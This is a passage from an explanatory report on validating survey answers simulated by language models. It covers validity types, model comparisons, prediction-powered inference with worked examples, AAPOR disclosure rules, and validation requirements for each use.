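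Researchers who forecast elections from Twitter tried to correct for who was in their data by weighting it. A silicon sampler can use the census to get the mix of personas right, so validation has to check the answers. For every group whose opinion a client will publish or act on, the researcher should compare the simulated answers with those of real members of the group. This can be expensive. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models are worst at simulating the people who cost the most to survey, and those are the people for whom simulation would save the most money.

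The demand for an explanation is the hardest to meet, since nobody can trace an answer about tariffs through billions of model parameters. But a researcher can predict where a simulation will work and where it will fail. Morris and colleagues argued that their simulation works when answers follow from political identity. To test this, they could rank 40 questions from a forthcoming survey by how well party should predict the answers, and publish the ranking in advance. If the errors were no larger for the lowest-ranked questions than for the highest-ranked ones, the explanation would be wrong.

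A long record of success can reasonably matter more than an explanation when a company simulates the same question every month and regularly checks the results against a poll. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a record is less persuasive for a new question, because a client needs some explanation of why the method works to judge whether the new question resembles the ones in the record.

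For a simulated survey, the closest equivalent of Gayo-Avello's baseline is the last poll on the question. The researcher should also choose the measure of success in advance. Gayo-Avello's own tweet-based forecast for 2008 correctly named the next president but got the winner in Texas wrong, so whether it succeeded depends on which result it was meant to predict.

Testing a method on more than one election reduces the risk of mistaking luck for accuracy. Metaxas and colleagues describe a study that used Google searches to predict congressional races. In its best group of races, it picked 81% of the winners in 2008 but only 34% in 2010. Gayo-Avello found a more promising record in France, where one team's analysis of tweets predicted two votes in 2012 more accurately than the previous election's results did. Its mean absolute error was 3.3 points against 4.7 in the presidential run-off, and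 2.4 against 4.7 in the first round of the legislative elections. But the votes were only five weeks apart, so the second was a weak test of whether the method would keep working.

A simulated survey can test a method on many questions at once, and more questions make a lucky result less likely if they are independent. A method with an even chance of beating its baseline on each question will win on at least four questions out of five 19% of the time, and on at least 15 out of 20 only 2% of the time. But 20 questions put to one model in one week share many of the model's errors, so five surveys of four questions each, spread over a year, would be better evidence than a single survey of 20.

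### What counts as accurate enough

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* argues that whether a synthetic sample is valid depends on its use, and distinguishes three kinds of validity. Predictive validity is how closely each simulated answer matches the answer of the real person the persona is based on. Distributional validity is whether the simulated answers as a whole have the same average, spread and shape as the human answers. Substantive validity is whether the relationships an analyst wants to study, such as differences between age groups, are the same as in the human data. A researcher filling in missing answers needs predictive validity, while one describing the range of public opinion needs distributional validity.

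The study gave four language models the profiles of people who had taken a 2024 European Union survey about AI. It also trained statistical models, including a random forest, on the human answers. These are some of the results for 10,935 people's general attitude to AI, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Source of answers | Typical error per person (RMSE) | Spread (people = 1) | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
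| Random forest | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.79 | 1.33 | −0.18 |

Claude was the best of the language models at predicting individuals, but its answers had only about half the spread of human answers. GPT predicted individuals less accurately but reproduced the range of opinion better. The random forest had the smallest errors and the narrowest spread because minimizing squared error favors average answers. If half the people with a certain profile would answer 2 and half would answer 4, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 3 for all of them. Such predictions are sensible for filling in missing answers, but a chart of them would show a public with hardly any strong opinions.

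A model's answers can vary widely and still be inaccurate. Grok's answers varied more than people's and were also too low on average. All four models were too negative about specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring staff, by 0.26 to 0.69 points. The personas came from real respondents, so we cannot tell from these results whether a researcher who invented personas would have obtained the right mix of people.

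In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) propose a procedure for companies that simulate their customers to decide, for each customer group, whether to trust the simulation, correct it or not use it. They distinguish personas that represent the wrong people from personas that represent the right people but give the wrong answers.

The company starts with the cheapest check, comparing the personas with its customer records. It weights the personas to match its customers and rejects them if the effective sample size of 10,000 personas falls below 100. Next, it repeats the simulation with other models and rejects the personas if the rank correlation between any two models' orderings of the customer groups is below 0.5. If the personas pass both checks, the company surveys some real customers. Within each group, it calculates how much the real answers rise, on average,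 when the simulated answers rise by one point. This slope should be 1, but Tigre and Souto accept anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

In a hypothetical example, a company surveys 200 customers about a new cleaning product. It trusts the simulation for urban women aged 25 to 34, where the slope is 1.12, and rejects it for rural women over 55, where the slope is 0.48.

The range is more lenient than it looks. At a slope of 0.5, the simulation exaggerates differences between people twofold and still passes. The slope also ignores constant errors, so a simulation that overstates everybody's interest by 20 points can have a perfect slope of 1. And 200 people are too few to reliably tell the groups' slopes apart. Even with only three equal groups, if real and simulated answers correlated at 0.3, each slope would have a standard error of about 0.4, and the gap between 1.12 and 0.48 could easily be chance.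 Tigre and Souto also treat slopes inside the range inconsistently, in one passage as a reason to correct the simulation and in another as a reason to trust it.

Their best rule is that checks without human data can only count against a simulation. If three models give three different answers, at least two are wrong, but if they agree, they may all be making the same error, as Miklian and colleagues found when they simulated software developers.

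Other proposals avoid fixed thresholds. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* rejects a single overall score because the weights would be arbitrary and the score could hide the failure that matters most for a given use. Rothschild and colleagues also set no universal benchmarks. They ask whether a model performs the intended task, how well, whether the result holds when the prompt or model changes, and whether repeating the process gives the same result. This flexibility makes it easier for a company to decide afterwards that its result was good enough. A reasonable compromise is to derive the threshold from the decision and write it down before seeing the results. If a charity would launch a campaign at 60% support but not at 50%, it can tolerate an error of 2 points but not one of 10.

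The proposals also differ on how much a successful validation covers. Tigre and Souto limit trust to one family of questions, one version of a model and the present. Rothschild and colleagues warn that success at one task may not carry over to another, but they also list validate-then-simulate as a possible workflow. Critics of that approach want human data from each new setting. A researcher can satisfy both sides by collecting a modest number of human answers to every new question, and can use those answers for more than testing the simulation.

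### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a human sample to measure a model's error and then removes it. The researcher needs simulated answers from a large number of personas. For a smaller number of real people, the researcher also needs both their own answers and those of personas built from their descriptions, using the same model and prompt. Then

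estimate = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

where the second average covers only the people who have both.

Suppose 62% of 10,000 synthetic respondents support a policy. Among 500 real people, 270 (54%) support it, while 305 (61%) of their simulated versions do. The model overstates support among these people by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 + (54 − 61) = 55%.

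The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, combines the standard errors of the simulated average and the correction. The average of the 10,000 simulated answers has a standard error of 0.5 points. The standard error of the correction depends on how often people and their simulated versions disagree. Suppose that, of 500 people, 56 oppose the policy while their simulated versions support it, and 21 support it while their simulated versions oppose it, for a total of 77 disagreements (15.4%). The difference between each person's answer and the simulated one is −1, 0 or 1, and the variance of these differences is 0.154 − 0.07² = 0.149. The correction therefore has a standard error of √(0.149/500), or 1.7 points, and the estimate's standard error is √(0.5² + 1.7²) = 1.8 points.

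The 500 human answers alone have a standard error of 2.2 points, and reducing that to 1.8 would take about 770 people. The simulation has therefore saved about 270 interviews, or about $1,200 at Verasight's prices.

The saving depends on how well the model predicts individuals. The model overstates support by 7 points in every row of this table.

| People whose simulated answer is wrong (of 500) | Standard error (points) | Human sample of equal precision |
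|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1.2 | 1,600 |
| 77 | 1.8 | 770 |
| 121 | 2.2 | 500 |
| 245 | 3.2 | 250 |

At 121 wrong answers, the simulation adds nothing. The last row shows roughly what to expect if the simulated answers are unrelated to the individuals they are meant to represent. In that case, the correction adds so much noise that the researcher would do better to discard the simulation.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by weighting the simulated answers according to how well they predict the human ones. If they are useless, the weight is close to zero and the result is that of the human survey. With the best weight and an unlimited number of simulated answers, a survey of *n* people is as precise as a human-only survey of *n*/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers. In the worked example *r* is 0.69, so 500 people could give the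 precision of up to about 960. At 0.20, the average Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, the limit would be 521.

Results from a real survey fall between these figures. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* describes a study of what Americans had eaten the day before, in which adding 10,000 simulated answers to 100 human ones made the sample about as informative as 115 human answers. Women of the same age, weight and ethnicity reported eating between about 500 and 2,500 calories, and a model given only their demographic traits can't tell them apart.

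Even the 15% may overstate what a language model adds to a well-run poll. A regression on age, party and past vote could supply the predicted answers instead, and pollsters already gain some precision by weighting on those traits. A company that sells this method should therefore compare it with a weighted human sample.

The method also assumes that the people who supply the correction represent the target population. Suppose graduates are 40% of the population, and the model overstates support by 1 point among graduates and by 11 points among everyone else. The average overstatement is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7 points. If 80% of the 500 people are graduates, the measured overstatement is only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 points, and the corrected estimate is 59% instead of 55%. The standard error does not reflect this mistake. Weighting the 500 by education would fix it unless people who volunteer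 for surveys differ from others with the same education. The sample therefore needs as much care as any poll, even though it is smaller.

Tigre and Souto propose a correction for people who don't reply. The company needs the traits and simulated answers of everyone it invited, and a record of who responded. It then estimates each person's chance of responding. If a respondent had a one in 20 chance, the difference between her real answer and her predicted answer counts 20 times. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model of who responds or the model of what people answer is right.

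The method still fails if people's willingness to respond depends on the answers they would give, in ways that their recorded traits do not explain. When Tigre and Souto simulated this, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it at most 0.2% of the time. A company that buys answers from a ready-made panel usually can't use the method, because it doesn't know who declined.

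Correcting the overall figure can also make the figures for some groups worse. In the graduate example, subtracting 7 points from everyone turns a 1-point overstatement among graduates into a 6-point understatement. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Krsteski and colleagues in which such a correction reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. A researcher who wants to publish figures for graduates needs a separate correction for them. If that correction were based on 100 graduates, it would have a standard error of about 4 points.

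Gligorić suggests that researchers with a small interviewing budget question more people of the kinds whose answers the model predicts with the least confidence. This works as long as the researchers record each person's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly.

### What researchers must disclose

The most detailed professional rules are in AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June. The Code defines participants as human beings and excludes digital twins and other AI-generated responses. It also reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people.

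Anyone who publishes results must disclose several things immediately, including:

- whether the sample was a probability sample, a non-probability sample (such as volunteers), AI-generated or a mixture
- how the researcher generated any AI responses
- how many human responses there were
- what tasks AI performed, and at which steps researchers validated its output
- the limitations of the design, including those of the AI tools

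AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the list for its Transparency Initiative, repeats the requirement to describe how AI responses were produced.

Heartland Forward published its simulated figures on maternal health as a "poll" in March 2026, before the amendment. Calling them a poll would now conflict with the Code. The Public Sentiment Institute, which added AI agents to its sample, would have to report 373 human responses and make clear that the rest of its sample was not human.

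The Code is stricter about disclosure than about accuracy. Researchers have a general duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that their results are valid, but the Code doesn't require a simulation to pass any particular test, and it doesn't require a baseline or a dated forecast. A researcher may even comply by stating that information about validation is unknown or unavailable. Such a statement at least warns careful readers, and a rule requiring a particular test might soon be out of date.

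In their example statement for synthetic data, Rothschild and colleagues explain that a margin of error cannot be calculated from such responses. They advise against reporting the number of AI instances, because it depends on technical details and is a poor guide to quality, though their example begins by reporting 500 synthetic responses. For work that others may want to reproduce, they also recommend disclosing the model's name and version, the dates of use, the prompts, the settings, any code and any known biases. A second team would need nearly all of this to repeat a simulation, so these disclosures are the minimum for any published claim of accuracy. According to AAPOR's *Task Force on Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research Report*, a new subcommittee will continue to expand the guidance.

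Survey organisations differ on whether to use simulated answers at all. Pew Research Center rules out creating or modelling synthetic public opinion, and promises to describe any meaningful use of AI in a report's methodology (Deane, 2026). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, is more open to them. Its *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* argues for human data, but one of its researchers was scheduled to present a method for combining synthetic respondents with probability-based human panels at AAPOR's 2026 conference (NORC, 2026). The social research company Verian holds that synthetic samples cannot replace the legitimacy of human responses, especially when research informs public policy. All three conduct research with human respondents and have an interest in its survival, so their positions are weaker evidence than the tests of accuracy.

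### Requirements by use

Piloting a questionnaire needs the least validation, because people review the questions before anyone relies on the answers. Rothschild and colleagues describe running simulated respondents through a questionnaire to find faults such as a question that appears to the wrong people. Gligorić suggests comparing several wordings, such as "How often do you eat fruit?" and "Yesterday, did you eat any fruit?" The researcher can list the faults the simulation finds, run a small human pilot, and count how many of those faults were real and how many the simulation missed.

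For experiments, the researcher should register the predicted effects before fieldwork and state whether the aim is to rank the treatments or estimate the size of their effects.

Published opinion figures need the most evidence, because readers will take them as facts about the public. A company that publishes them should record its predictions before the results are known, as Verasight did for 14 Senate races, and do this for several surveys in a row. It should also allow for error in the surveys. On evenly split questions, a random sample of 500 people differs from the true figure by about 1.8 points on average, so even a perfect simulation would appear to be off by that much.

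A council could use a simulation to prepare for a policy consultation, by listing likely objections and redrafting an unclear proposal, but the simulation cannot take the place of residents. The council can then test the simulation by comparing its list with the objections that residents raise.

AAPOR wrote its rules for opinion research, not for the preference data that developers use to train chatbots, so the entries for preference data in the table below are all inferences. Prediction-powered inference can correct the estimated percentage of users who prefer one chatbot to another, but not the individual choices used for training, so a developer also needs to check how people respond to the finished chatbot.

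Unmarked entries in the table reflect professional guidance or ordinary research practice. A dagger (†) marks an inference from the evidence on tweets and synthetic respondents.

| Use | Quantity wanted | Human evidence needed | Baseline | Forward test | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloting a questionnaire | Faults in wording and question order | Small human pilot | Expert review† | List the faults before the human pilot† | Generally none required |
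| Experiments | Ranking of treatments, or size of effects | The same experiment on people | Experts' forecasts; average effect in similar studies† | Register predictions before fieldwork† | What AI did; number of human participants |
| Published opinion figures | Percentages for the public and for each group reported | Representative sample answering the same question† | Last poll; small fresh sample† | Dated predictions for several later surveys† | How the answers were generated; number of human responses; no "poll" or "survey" label if AI is the main source |
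| Policy consultation | Views and reasons of the people affected | Participation by those people | Objections raised in the last similar consultation† | List expected objections before consulting† | Simulated views reported separately from residents' views† |
| Preference data | Share of users who prefer each answer, by group† | Human choices on a random sample of the comparisons, with extra ones where people are divided† | Most popular answer; another person's choice† | Blind ratings of the finished chatbot by new users† | Share of choices that were simulated; model and prompt† |
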